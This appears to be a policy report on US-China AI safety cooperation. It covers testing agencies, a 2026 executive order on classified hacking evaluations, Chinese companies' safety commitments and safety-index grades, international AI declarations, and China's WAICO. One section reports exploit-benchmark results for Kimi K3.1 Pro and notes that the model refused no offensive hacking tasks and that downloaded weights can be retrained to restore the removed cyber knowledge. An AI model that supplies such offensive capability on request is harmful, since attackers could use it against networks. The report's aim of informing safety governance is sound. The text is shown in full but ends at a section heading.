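Asia Society's central argument is that both governments have an "expertise-authority gap": the people who understand frontier models lack power, and those in power lack the means to evaluate the models. Neither country has one body that combines model testing, security powers, industrial policy, diplomacy and access to the top leadership. The table arranges the main agencies by what they could contribute.

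| Task | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models | CAISI; the Energy Department for nuclear risks | Shanghai AI Laboratory, CAICT and others |
| Cyber and domestic security | National Security Agency (NSA), the cyber defence agency CISA, the National Cyber Director | Ministries of Public Security and State Security, Cyberspace Administration |
| Industry and technology | Commerce Department, White House science office | NDRC, industry ministry, science ministry |
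| Diplomacy | State Department | Foreign ministry |
| Military use | Department of War | People's Liberation Army |
| Trade talks | Treasury | Vice Premier He Lifeng, commerce ministry |

On the American side, CAISI has the most experience with commercial models but cannot stop their release. The NSA has far more influence, but it is an unlikely choice to open talks with Beijing because it is an intelligence agency with an offensive cyber mission. The Energy Department is a less obvious candidate, but its nuclear security agency and national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological dangers in a top-secret setting since April 2024.

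China's Cyberspace Administration has the most power over companies, because developers must pass its security assessments before offering a chatbot to the public. It is mainly concerned with controlling information. The NDRC is gaining influence over AI, mostly through planning and computing infrastructure. The foreign ministry represents China in international talks, but it depends on outside experts, such as Xue's institute at Tsinghua, and cannot instruct the police, the army or the NDRC.

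Asia Society is right that this slows cooperation. The lack of a single body is a weaker objection, since governments routinely send delegations drawn from several agencies, and Asia Society expects a layered arrangement with technical channels under political supervision. It matters more whether someone senior can make the testers attend and then act on what they learn. According to Asia Society, American officials, including those at CAISI, had not engaged seriously with China's AI safety community by mid-2026, even at international meetings where both were present. This was a choice they could have reversed without a new agency.

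### The executive order of June 2026

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), partly settled which American agencies could take part. The order, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to create a classified process for measuring models' hacking ability. The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, which the government helps to choose. The scheme is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a licensing requirement.

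An earlier draft, from May, allowed up to 90 days of access, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's analysis, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The draft also left the commerce secretary out of the consultations. The final version includes the secretary, acting through the director of NIST, CAISI's parent agency, but does not name CAISI.

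The order strengthens American testing, but it gives the decisions to an intelligence agency and makes the benchmark secret, so American officials could hardly show it to Chinese counterparts. The order also covers only hacking, which Asia Society considers an especially sensitive subject between the two countries because of Chinese operations against American infrastructure. Asia Society suggests that nuclear and biological misuse may be easier to discuss, since neither government wants third parties to gain those capabilities. CAISI's published methods and some of the Energy Department's work on safeguards would be easier to share than anything the NSA produces under the order.

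### Why it matters that trade officials lead

The AI talks grew out of trade negotiations, so Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent became the leading American official. He Lifeng oversees the trade talks for China. This channel led to the September 2026 agreement on a regular AI dialogue.

Bessent and He Lifeng can get decisions from their leaders that a testing institute could not. Bessent is close to Trump, while He Lifeng sits on the Politburo and retains influence in the NDRC. The June order also gives Bessent's department a formal role in AI security, including a clearinghouse through which companies and agencies coordinate the repair of software flaws.

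But neither Bessent nor He Lifeng controls what the other side would most want to discuss. The Treasury has little experience with AI, and Bessent's small staff must coordinate many agencies that want to take part in the talks. In China, Cai Qi, Xi Jinping's chief of staff, oversees the Cyberspace Administration, and Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang oversees innovation policy. He Lifeng could therefore promise to exchange test results, but other people would have to approve the exchange.

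Having trade officials lead the talks also puts AI safety alongside tariffs and export controls. Negotiators can offer progress on one in return for concessions on the other, which could help start a dialogue, but a dispute over chips could also halt talks about biological weapons. Both governments could limit that risk by giving the testers their own schedule of meetings, with trade officials supervising from a distance. Asia Society suggests watching whether Zeng Yi, director of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, joins the Chinese team, as a sign of how Beijing intends to approach the talks.

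### Could China join the Network now?

China could now nominate CnAISDA, which describes itself as representing China and says it wants to work more closely with safety institutes around the world. The Network's shift towards the science of measurement also helps, because discussing how to report uncertainty reveals much less than discussing an unreleased model.

The larger obstacles are in Washington. The US government has told CAISI to assess "adversary" AI, and it would have to accept Chinese testers as colleagues. It would also have to decide what CAISI may do with the Beijing Academy, the CnAISDA member on the US Entity List. The listing does not forbid non-commercial contact, but AI Frontiers expects it to discourage such contact. American legislators have also proposed restricting joint AI research with China.

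Beijing would need to give CnAISDA some staff and say who directs it, so that other members knew whom it spoke for. Its testers would have to share their methods and results in enough detail for others to check them. Beijing would also have to want membership, and it has its own alternative, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, whose creation it announced in Shanghai in July 2026 (People's Daily's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026)).

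Singapore looks like the best intermediary, since it belongs to the Network and has already worked with the Beijing Academy. It could test an open-weight model with a Chinese laboratory, using the Network's published guidance, and share the results with China and the United States. No country would have to reveal secrets or change its Network membership. Britain also has useful contacts, and Chinese testers already use its software, but its joint work with CAISI on Kimi K3 may make it look less neutral to Beijing.

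As an intermediary, Singapore could pass on only what each side was willing to share. It would need permission to relay American findings about unreleased models, and it could not commit either government to act on a warning.

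## What safety commitments have Chinese companies signed, and have they kept them?

Chinese companies have signed two sets of voluntary promises. A few joined the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Britain and South Korea organised for the Seoul summit in May 2024. Many more joined a domestic set, which a Chinese industry alliance launched in December 2024. No Chinese signatory appears to have kept the main Seoul promise, which was to publish a framework by February 2025 for managing severe risks. The leading American signatories published frameworks, but several have since weakened their promises to stop if a model becomes too dangerous.

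### What the Seoul signatories promised

Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, made the commitments on 21 May 2024. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy in an archive of AI policy documents, lists what they promised. Each company promises to assess a model's risks before releasing it and, where appropriate, before and during training. It also promises to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how it chose them, and give specific examples. It must describe how it will keep risks below the thresholds and what it will do if a model reaches one. If no precaution can bring the risk below the threshold, the company promises not to develop or deploy the model.

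The other paragraphs cover accountability. Signatories agree to assign staff and resources to the work, report publicly on how they carry it out, and explain what part governments, academics and other outsiders play. They had until the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025, to publish a framework setting out their approach.

Anyone can check whether a company has published a framework, but it is much harder to know whether the company would abandon a valuable model, because each company sets its own thresholds and nobody enforces them. The text also lets companies change their approach as the science develops, as long as they explain the changes publicly.

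### Which Chinese companies signed

Zhipu AI was the only Chinese company among the original 16 signatories. At the time, it had the third-largest market share among Chinese firms selling language models to businesses, according to *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025). The organisers had approached other Chinese companies before the summit, and Singer cautions that those that did not sign were not necessarily uninterested.

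The UK government's list of signatories, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), gained more names on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit. MLex (2025) reported a significant increase in Chinese signatories and named MiniMax, a developer backed by Alibaba and Tencent. The start-up 01.AI appears to have joined as well.

DeepSeek and Alibaba had still not signed the Seoul commitments by mid-2026. Baidu, Tencent, Huawei and Moonshot AI were not original signatories either, and none appears to have joined since. The commitments have therefore never covered most of the Chinese companies whose models attract attention abroad.

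### The industry alliance's commitments

The domestic commitments came from the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a consortium guided by China's industry ministry. The ministry's think tank, CAICT, runs the alliance's secretariat. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) lists 17 initial signatories, including Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei, DeepSeek and ByteDance's cloud business. Moonshot did not sign, but Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI did, under their registered names.

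The text contains six promises. Companies will:

- appoint a leader and a team responsible for safety
- test models before each release or update
- protect training data and users' data
- secure the hardware and software on which their models run
- tell the public what their models can do and where they may fail
- study frontier risks, including "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots.

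Singer found enough similar and even identical wording that he concluded the Seoul commitments had directly inspired the alliance's. He also thought the ministry's backing gave the alliance's commitments weight. An earlier pledge from the alliance had laid the groundwork for China's binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, so voluntary commitments like these may lead to regulation.

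CAICT and several partners presented a revised version at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. It added international cooperation and the prevention of frontier risks, according to 汪 (2025), writing for a Chinese technology news site. AI Frontiers noted that DeepSeek was absent from this second round. That may mean little, because a defender of the alliance has replied that the new text was a plan for future work and that companies had not yet been able to sign it.

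### How the two texts compare

| | Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Alliance commitments, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Levels of severe risk the company would find intolerable, with reasons and examples | "Realistic safety risk baselines" |
| Stopping | No development or deployment if the risk stays above the threshold | No equivalent |
| Outside testing | Internal and external red-teaming; companies consider independent and government evaluations "as appropriate" | Red-teaming by experts, who may all be employees |
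| Disclosure | A published framework by February 2025, and public reports on carrying it out | Information on safety measures, capabilities, limits and risks; no framework or deadline |
| Open-source models | No specific clause | "Appropriate safety measures" |

The resemblance Singer describes is real for testing and transparency, but the alliance's commitments leave out the central idea of the Seoul text. A company could fulfil all of them without naming a risk that would make it stop. Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive when Beijing wanted to show support for the industry. The tests the alliance's text emphasises are also mostly about reliability, in fields such as education, health care, finance and law.

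The Chinese text is stronger on data protection, and it at least mentions open-source releases. The Seoul commitments cover the security of unreleased weights, which helps little when a company intends to publish them.

### Have the signatories published frameworks?

AI Frontiers concluded in October 2025 that no Chinese company had fulfilled the Seoul commitments. Sources disagree about Zhipu, now called Z.ai. That November, the Future of Life Institute (2025), an American non-profit, listed the company's framework as published and partly implemented. But its *AI Safety Index* (2026), released the following July, found that Z.ai had no published framework. The later finding is more credible because it rests on newer evidence and agrees with AI Frontiers. The index does not cover MiniMax or 01.AI.

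Seven outside experts graded nine companies for the index, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. The experts included Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. The overall scores below are on a scale from 0 to 4.3.

| Company | Signed at Seoul or later | Published framework | Grade for framework | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
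| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | B- | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | C+ | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | C- | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | Yes | No | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | D | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | No | No | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Yes | No | F | 0.33 |

Every American company in the table published a framework, and no Chinese company did. The French company Mistral also signed but did not publish one, so nationality is not the whole explanation. Publishing a framework does not guarantee good practice, since xAI published one and still scored lower overall than Z.ai and Alibaba. Both Chinese companies also scored higher than Meta and xAI, with a C-, on current harms, which include performance on safety benchmarks and the handling of incidents.

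The reviewers credited Z.ai with being more open than its Chinese peers and with having some useful incident-response arrangements. But they attributed its grade largely to Chinese regulation and described leaving extreme risks entirely to the government as "complete passivity". Chinese developers' own accounts partly support this. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* found that developers generally treat safety as a matter of complying with rules rather than a research priority of their own.

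The index relies mainly on public documents, so it can't always distinguish a company that does little from one that discloses little. The institute gave its reviewers an explanation of Chinese regulation to reduce this problem. It also sent companies a survey. Z.ai completed it, but Alibaba and DeepSeek did not, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). xAI and Mistral didn't reply either.

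There is less evidence on whether companies have kept the alliance's commitments. In July 2025, DeepSeek and other signatories reportedly described how they had carried them out, but these were the companies' own accounts. That month CAICT also released tests of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. According to ChinAI, it rated nine medium risk and four lower. CAICT left the names out of most of the results, so the public could rarely use them to check whether a particular company had kept its promises.

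### Did American companies keep their promise to stop?

American companies have published safety frameworks but have not always kept them intact. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a red line. Anthropic, for example, replaced a commitment to pause with a promise to consider pausing, depending on what competitors were doing. OpenAI's framework lets it adjust its requirements in response to competitors, and the company's leaders can overrule its safety advisory group.

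These changes do not automatically breach the Seoul commitments, which allow revisions. But the clause on stopping contains no exception for a company whose rivals continue. A policy that makes the decision to stop depend on competitors is hard to reconcile with that clause, even if the company announces the change.

The companies argue that pausing alone would let a less careful developer take the lead without making anyone safer. This is a serious objection to unilateral promises, but it applied equally in May 2024, when the companies signed. The same argument gives Chinese firms little reason to adopt a stricter rule than their American rivals now follow. Still, a published framework lets outsiders see when a company weakens its commitments, and Z.ai has not published any thresholds.

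### The Shanghai framework

In July 2025, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Concordia AI published the closest Chinese equivalent to the frameworks promised in Seoul. It covers misuse, accidents, loss of control and wider risks to society. Its thresholds are red lines, which mark outcomes that developers should never accept, and yellow lines, which are early warnings.

A model that has crossed neither line is in the green zone, where developers can release it normally and keep monitoring it. In the yellow zone, they need stronger safeguards and a controlled release. In the red zone, they should suspend development, deployment or both. The red-zone rule is much closer to the Seoul clause on stopping than anything in the alliance's text.

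In its first tests, in 2025, the laboratory found no model in the red zone. Most models were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation, and the testers could not rule out the yellow zone for most models on biological and chemical risks. None had crossed the yellow line for hacking, but that is weak evidence about the far more capable models of late 2026.

AI Frontiers cites the framework as evidence that Chinese researchers were adapting methods from abroad, but the framework does not bind any company. Zhipu or MiniMax could adopt it, add their own procedures for deciding on a release, and so meet most of the Seoul promise, though well after the deadline.

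### Kimi K3.1 Pro: a safety measure in an open-weight model

Moonshot, which was on neither original list of signatories, took one of the most concrete safety measures of any Chinese developer. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. Baptista (2026) reported in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* that about a week before the release, Beijing had proposed export controls on AI tools that generate malware.

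Moonshot noticed that the model became steadily better at exploiting software flaws as training continued. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company traced the skill to security material in the general data used midway through training and to security exercises in the later stage, in which the model learns by attempting tasks. Moonshot removed both but kept the ordinary programming tasks.

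It then compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts. In its internal test, a model receives a program's source code, the compiled program and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw. The model has three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing, with the usual defences switched on. The targets include the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet.

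| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores for the two other models. The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, and moved it from above DeepSeek's open model to below it. But the released model kept about five-sixths of the improvement over Kimi K3. Much of the ability to hack evidently comes from general programming skill, so a developer can remove only part of that ability without making the model worse at ordinary work.

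In the British institute's December tests, Kimi K3.1 Pro took over a small simulated company network in three of ten attempts, compared with two of ten for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 (Martin, 2026, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*). Each successful attack cost about $42. The networks again had no active defenders, and neither model completed the hardest one. Kimi refused none of the tasks, so the testers didn't need to jailbreak it.

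Removing data has one advantage over teaching a model to refuse, because a user can't recover missing knowledge just by rewording a request. But someone who has downloaded the weights can train the model further on the material Moonshot left out. Moonshot can't recall those copies, monitor their use or update them. Anthropic, by contrast, restricts who can use Mythos and can block dangerous requests.

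Moonshot justified the release by comparing K3.1 Pro with existing models. It aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and it judged that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. It also argued that open models help defenders, such as teams checking old software that rarely gets a security review. This argument has merit, especially for organisations that cannot send their code to an American company.

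The relative standard protects less than a Seoul threshold. It rises whenever a closed model improves, so it could eventually permit the release of almost any capability. It also treats a closed model and a downloadable one as similar once enough time has passed, although only the closed model's developer can still limit its use. UK AISI estimated in July that open models trailed closed ones at hacking by four to seven months, which gives defenders little time to prepare. Even so, Moonshot stated a rule for releases and published a comparison with and without its safety measure, which Maier calls rare and worth asking of other developers.

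### Why sign when the government stayed out?

Zhipu could sign at Seoul without its government, but its reasons for signing can only be inferred. The text made signing easy because it included no inspections or penalties and let the company write its own thresholds. Zhipu and Mistral both missed the deadline for producing a framework, and both stayed on the list of signatories.

The text of the commitments also limited the political risk of signing. It encourages companies to consult their "home governments" (Beijing, in Zhipu's case) and share sensitive details with them. It does not require Zhipu to give British or American testers a model before release.

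In return, Zhipu gained recognition abroad. The UK government advertised Chinese companies' participation in its announcement and named Zhipu alongside OpenAI and Google. This recognition is useful to a company that sells to businesses and wants foreign customers to trust it.

But the ease of signing can't be the whole explanation, because the other Chinese companies that the organisers approached could have signed on the same terms. Some may have been waiting for a domestic version with the ministry's support. Singer observes that governance ideas tend to last longer in China if people can trace them to Chinese roots, and most of the large companies signed once the alliance offered a domestic text.

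### Zhipu and the US Entity List

In January 2025, eight months after Zhipu signed in Seoul, the US Commerce Department added the company and several subsidiaries to the Entity List. Suppliers have since needed a licence to sell them goods and technology covered by American export rules, including advanced chips. The department said Zhipu's AI research was helping to modernise China's military. The company disputes this and, according to the Future of Life Institute, denies having military ties.

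The listing came about a month before the deadline for publishing safety frameworks. Zhipu's safety record was not the reason for it, so even an excellent framework would probably not have prevented it. Other Chinese companies could reasonably conclude that safety promises would not protect them from Washington. Zhipu also had less to gain from American goodwill after the listing, though it still had reason to seek customers elsewhere.

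It is less clear whether the listing affected companies' behaviour. MiniMax appeared on the Seoul list about three weeks later, so the listing did not deter every Chinese company. Zhipu also kept up some engagement. Its chief executive, Peng Zhang, signed a statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. Zhipu may have missed the deadline for other reasons, so there is no good evidence that the listing explains its failure to publish.

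Removal from the list still matters to Chinese companies. People whom Asia Society met in Shanghai in July 2026 asked for it more than any other gesture of American goodwill. Washington could offer to review Zhipu's listing if the company published a safety framework and accepted outside testing. But Washington would also have to resolve the allegation of military ties, which a safety framework does not address.

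## Which international AI declarations and institutions has China joined, declined or founded?

China has signed most of the broad international declarations on AI, backed the main United Nations initiatives and founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). It has stayed out of US-led groups and has not signed several of the more specific texts on severe risks and military AI. The United States supported nearly every such text until January 2025 and has been much more selective since then.

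| Forum | Date | What it asked of governments | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM summit on military AI, The Hague | Feb 2023 | Develop and use military AI responsibly | Signed | Signed |
| AI safety summit, Bletchley | Nov 2023 | Recognise frontier risks and cooperate on them | Signed | Signed |
| UN General Assembly | Mar 2024 | Promote safe AI for development | Co-sponsored | Proposed |
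| AI Seoul Summit, leaders | May 2024 | Build a network of safety institutes | Did not sign | Signed |
| AI Seoul Summit, ministers | May 2024 | Work out thresholds for severe risks | Did not sign | Signed |
| UN General Assembly | Jul 2024 | Help developing countries build AI capacity | Proposed | Co-sponsored |
| REAIM summit, Seoul | Sep 2024 | Apply more detailed principles to military AI | Declined | Endorsed |
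| AI Action Summit, Paris | Feb 2025 | Make AI inclusive and sustainable | Signed | Declined |
| REAIM summit, A Coruña | Feb 2026 | Put the military principles into practice | Declined | Declined |
| UN General Assembly | Feb 2026 | Appoint 40 experts to a scientific panel | Supported | Voted against |
| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi | Feb 2026 | Support voluntary schemes for access and trust | Endorsed | Endorsed |
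| APEC ministers, Chengdu | Jul 2026 | Cooperate on AI development in the region | Adopted, as host | Adopted, as a member |
| WAICO, Shanghai | Jul 2026 | Join a new organisation | Founded | Not a member |
| Paris Call | Nov 2026 | Support outside testing and share alerts | Did not sign | Did not sign |

The United States backed all seven of the texts from 2023 and 2024 but two of the seven since then. China backed four of the first seven and has backed five of the later ones. The reversal happened mostly because US policy changed under the Trump administration, which took office opposed to international rules for AI. The count is only a rough guide, because it gives a conference statement the same weight as a treaty.

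### The AI summits

In November 2023, China signed the Bletchley Declaration, which uses stronger language about the dangers of AI than most of the texts China has signed since. The signatories agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether intended or not. Wu Zhaohui, the Chinese delegate, argued in his speech that countries of every size have an equal right to develop and use AI, and Chinese diplomats have repeated that argument at nearly every meeting since.

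Six months later in Seoul, governments produced two texts that were more specific, and China signed neither. In the first, leaders of ten countries and the EU announced their plan for the Network. In the second, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to work out thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe unless someone reduced them. Their examples included a model that gives real help to someone building a chemical or biological weapon, and a model that can evade human oversight.

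China was among about 60 governments and organisations that endorsed the final statement of the Paris summit in February 2025, which the United States and Britain declined to sign. Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing led the Chinese delegation, which was more senior than the one at Bletchley. The statement dealt mainly with access to AI, jobs, market concentration and energy use. US Vice President JD Vance objected to excessive regulation and warned other countries against partnering with authoritarian governments on AI. The British government, by contrast, complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

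The Paris statement contained little about severe risks, and people who worried about those risks were among its critics. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the summit a missed opportunity. The signatures were therefore not a vote on safety, with China in favour and the United States against. China gave up nothing by signing, and it could present itself as the more cooperative of the two powers.

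China and the United States both endorsed the New Delhi declaration of February 2026, along with more than 80 others. The declaration called for secure and trustworthy AI, but the hosts made it easy to endorse by relying on voluntary schemes, such as a shared collection of testing tools and benchmarks. At the same summit, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, said that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. He evidently saw no conflict between that position and the American endorsement of a text that required so little.

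### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio leads, also came out of the Bletchley summit. China nominated Zeng Yi, then at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, to the advisory panel for the first edition, and China was still on the panel for the 2026 edition. TIME reported in February 2026 that the United States had declined to back the new edition after supporting the previous one.

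By then China was in one respect closer than the United States to a scientific report that Britain had started and a Canadian was leading work on. Nominating someone lets a government learn early what the report will contain, but doesn't commit it to accepting the findings. The report is still one of the few places where a Chinese nominee regularly discusses biological misuse and loss of control with Western experts.

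### The United Nations

In 2024 China and the United States each led a UN General Assembly resolution on AI and co-sponsored the other's. The American resolution, adopted in March, encouraged safe and trustworthy AI for development and called on states not to use systems that cannot operate in line with human rights law. China's resolution followed in July and asked richer countries to help poorer ones with skills, infrastructure and access to technology. It also called for a "non-discriminatory" business environment, which Chinese diplomats can cite against American export controls.

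Neither resolution is binding, and both exclude military uses. The United States supported China's resolution partly because it did not want to appear opposed to helping poor countries, and China could hardly object to a US resolution with more than 120 sponsors. Even so, this was the last time the two countries cooperated so easily on AI at the UN.

In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, UN members agreed to create two AI bodies, and they settled the details in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve as individuals and summarise the evidence without recommending particular policies. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting open to every member state.

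In February 2026, the General Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay opposed. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and said that governing AI was not a matter for the UN to dictate. That objection is hard to reconcile with the panel's powers, which are limited to publishing assessments. The more serious American worry was that a UN process would give authoritarian governments influence over how other countries use AI. The panel has two Chinese members, Song Haitao of Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Wang Jian, the founder of Alibaba's cloud business. It also has two American members, despite the US vote against the panel.

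The first Dialogue took place in Geneva in July 2026, a few days after the panel released its preliminary assessment. The US and China used it to present competing programmes. According to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), which relies on Reuters, the Americans argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs. The Chinese described their low-cost, open-source models as a public good that could reduce inequality between countries. Both arguments were about who benefits from AI and had little to do with dangerous models.

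Secretary-General António Guterres asked for much more on 23 November 2026, when he called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. His proposal conflicts directly with the American position. It fits China's stated preference for the UN, but independent oversight could mean outsiders examining Chinese laboratories, and Beijing's proposals strongly emphasize national sovereignty.

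### Military AI

The main international meetings on military AI are the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits, which the Netherlands and South Korea started. At the first summit, in The Hague in February 2023, China and the United States were among about 60 countries that signed a general call for responsible use. The United States also announced its own political declaration there, with more detailed promises about testing weapons and being able to switch them off. Dozens of countries later joined that declaration, but China did not.

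China attended the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, but declined to endorse its "blueprint for action". About 60 countries endorsed it, including the United States. The blueprint was more concrete than the 2023 text and stressed that humans should stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. China probably did not object to that principle, because Xi Jinping agreed to it with President Biden two months later. Beijing may have disliked other clauses, or preferred not to accept the principle in a document that American allies had drafted.

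Neither China nor the United States signed the declaration on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 countries present signed it. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Reuters that governments faced a prisoner's dilemma because they wanted limits on military AI but feared that rivals would not observe them. His description fits the American change of position better than the Chinese one. The United States had accepted similar principles 17 months earlier, when its rivals were no more trustworthy.

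China has long preferred to discuss military AI inside the UN, and in 2021 it submitted a position paper to the Geneva talks on conventional weapons. Those talks work by consensus, so any large military power can block a rule it dislikes. A REAIM summit can publish its text without China's agreement, which makes the summits less attractive to Beijing and less useful for limiting the Chinese military.

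### APEC and the Paris Call

The Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) is one of the few places where the Chinese and US governments still agree on texts about AI. It has 21 members, works by consensus and makes no binding rules. Meeting in South Korea in November 2025, its leaders endorsed a five-year AI initiative. In July 2026, under China's chairmanship, APEC ministers met in Chengdu and adopted a statement that sets out a framework for regional cooperation on AI development.

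China hoped for more at the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November. Chen Xu, the Chinese diplomat who chaired the senior officials, said beforehand that members had reached an important consensus on AI but gave no details (Stan, 2026, *APEC members reached consensus on safe AI use, China's Chen Xu says*). The forum's purpose is trade and growth, so its members discuss the safe use of AI mostly as a condition for selling and adopting it. An APEC text is useful evidence that American and Chinese officials can still agree on wording, but it is a poor substitute for an agreement on frontier risk.

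French president Emmanuel Macron promoted the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November 2026. The signatories included France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web reported that the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk (*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*).

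The United States and China stayed out of the Call, as did Google and Meta. Their absence especially weakens the promise to share alerts, because Beijing might not tell the signatories if a Chinese open-weight model helped someone attack a hospital network. But OpenAI and Anthropic signed, so the Call covers some of the world's most capable models even without the US government.

### How China came to found its own organisation

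Xi Jinping launched the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. It called for equal rights among states, respect for sovereignty, testing according to a system's level of risk, and human control. It also opposed exclusive groups and supported UN discussions about a new international institution for AI.

Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, alongside a 13-point action plan on AI development and governance. The plan included cooperation on safety, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* reported that Li warned the delegates, many from developing countries, of an emerging AI "monopoly". Xi promoted the idea at the APEC meeting that November. No country formally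 announced that it would join until the following summer.

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China, and Guterres attended. Representatives of 102 countries and international organisations came to that year's conference, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026), which means that many of those represented did not sign then. Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that several sent ambassadors, while Brunei and Togo sent ministers.

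### What WAICO is, and who belongs to it

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an "independent intergovernmental international organization" headquartered in Shanghai. It follows the purposes of the UN Charter but operates outside the UN system, according to Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026), so the General Assembly has no say over its budget or decisions. This is hard to reconcile with China's long-standing position that the UN should be the main forum. Beijing says the organisation will support the UN's work, and Guterres accepted this, at least in public. He told the conference that WAICO was a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative, according to the state news agency Xinhua.

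SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, written for European standards bodies that follow Chinese policy, gives the fullest outside description of WAICO. A Council of members makes the decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. Any state can join. The Council can admit other states and intergovernmental organisations as observers. It can also set up working groups, so it could create one on model testing without amending the treaty.

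The organisation has three declared priorities. It will help members build AI capacity through training, joint research and policy exchanges. It will match countries that need AI technology with those that can supply it, and encourage shared open-source projects. It will also support the UN's goals for development and digital cooperation. None of these priorities concerns dangerous capabilities in frontier models, although the founding agreement includes safety and reducing risk among its aims.

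SESEC's list from August names 37 members.

| Region | Members | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Asia, including Russia | 16 | China, Indonesia, Malaysia, Pakistan, Vietnam |
| Africa | 13 | Algeria, Ethiopia, Kenya, Senegal, South Africa |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 5 | Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela |
| Europe | 3 | Belarus, Georgia, Serbia |

A Chinese government-linked centre estimated that these countries have nearly half of the world's territory and population. The population estimate is high, since they have about 3.3 billion of the world's 8.2 billion people, including 1.4 billion in China. India, the world's most populous country, was not on the list, nor were Nigeria, Mexico, Egypt, Saudi Arabia or any member of the EU or the G7.

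Kenya belongs to both WAICO and the Network, which shows that a government can work with both. Joining both makes sense for a country that wants access to American and British testing methods as well as Chinese training and models.

By November WAICO existed more in law than in practice. On 6 November China's legislature approved the agreement to establish it (*全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定*, Beijing Daily, 2026). Three days later the foreign ministry announced that China was the first country to ratify the agreement and that WAICO had 38 founding members. Its spokesman still spoke of preparations and of getting the organisation running (曹 and 孙, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, Xinhua, 2026). The other founding members had signed the agreement but not yet ratified it.

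### Beijing's case for WAICO

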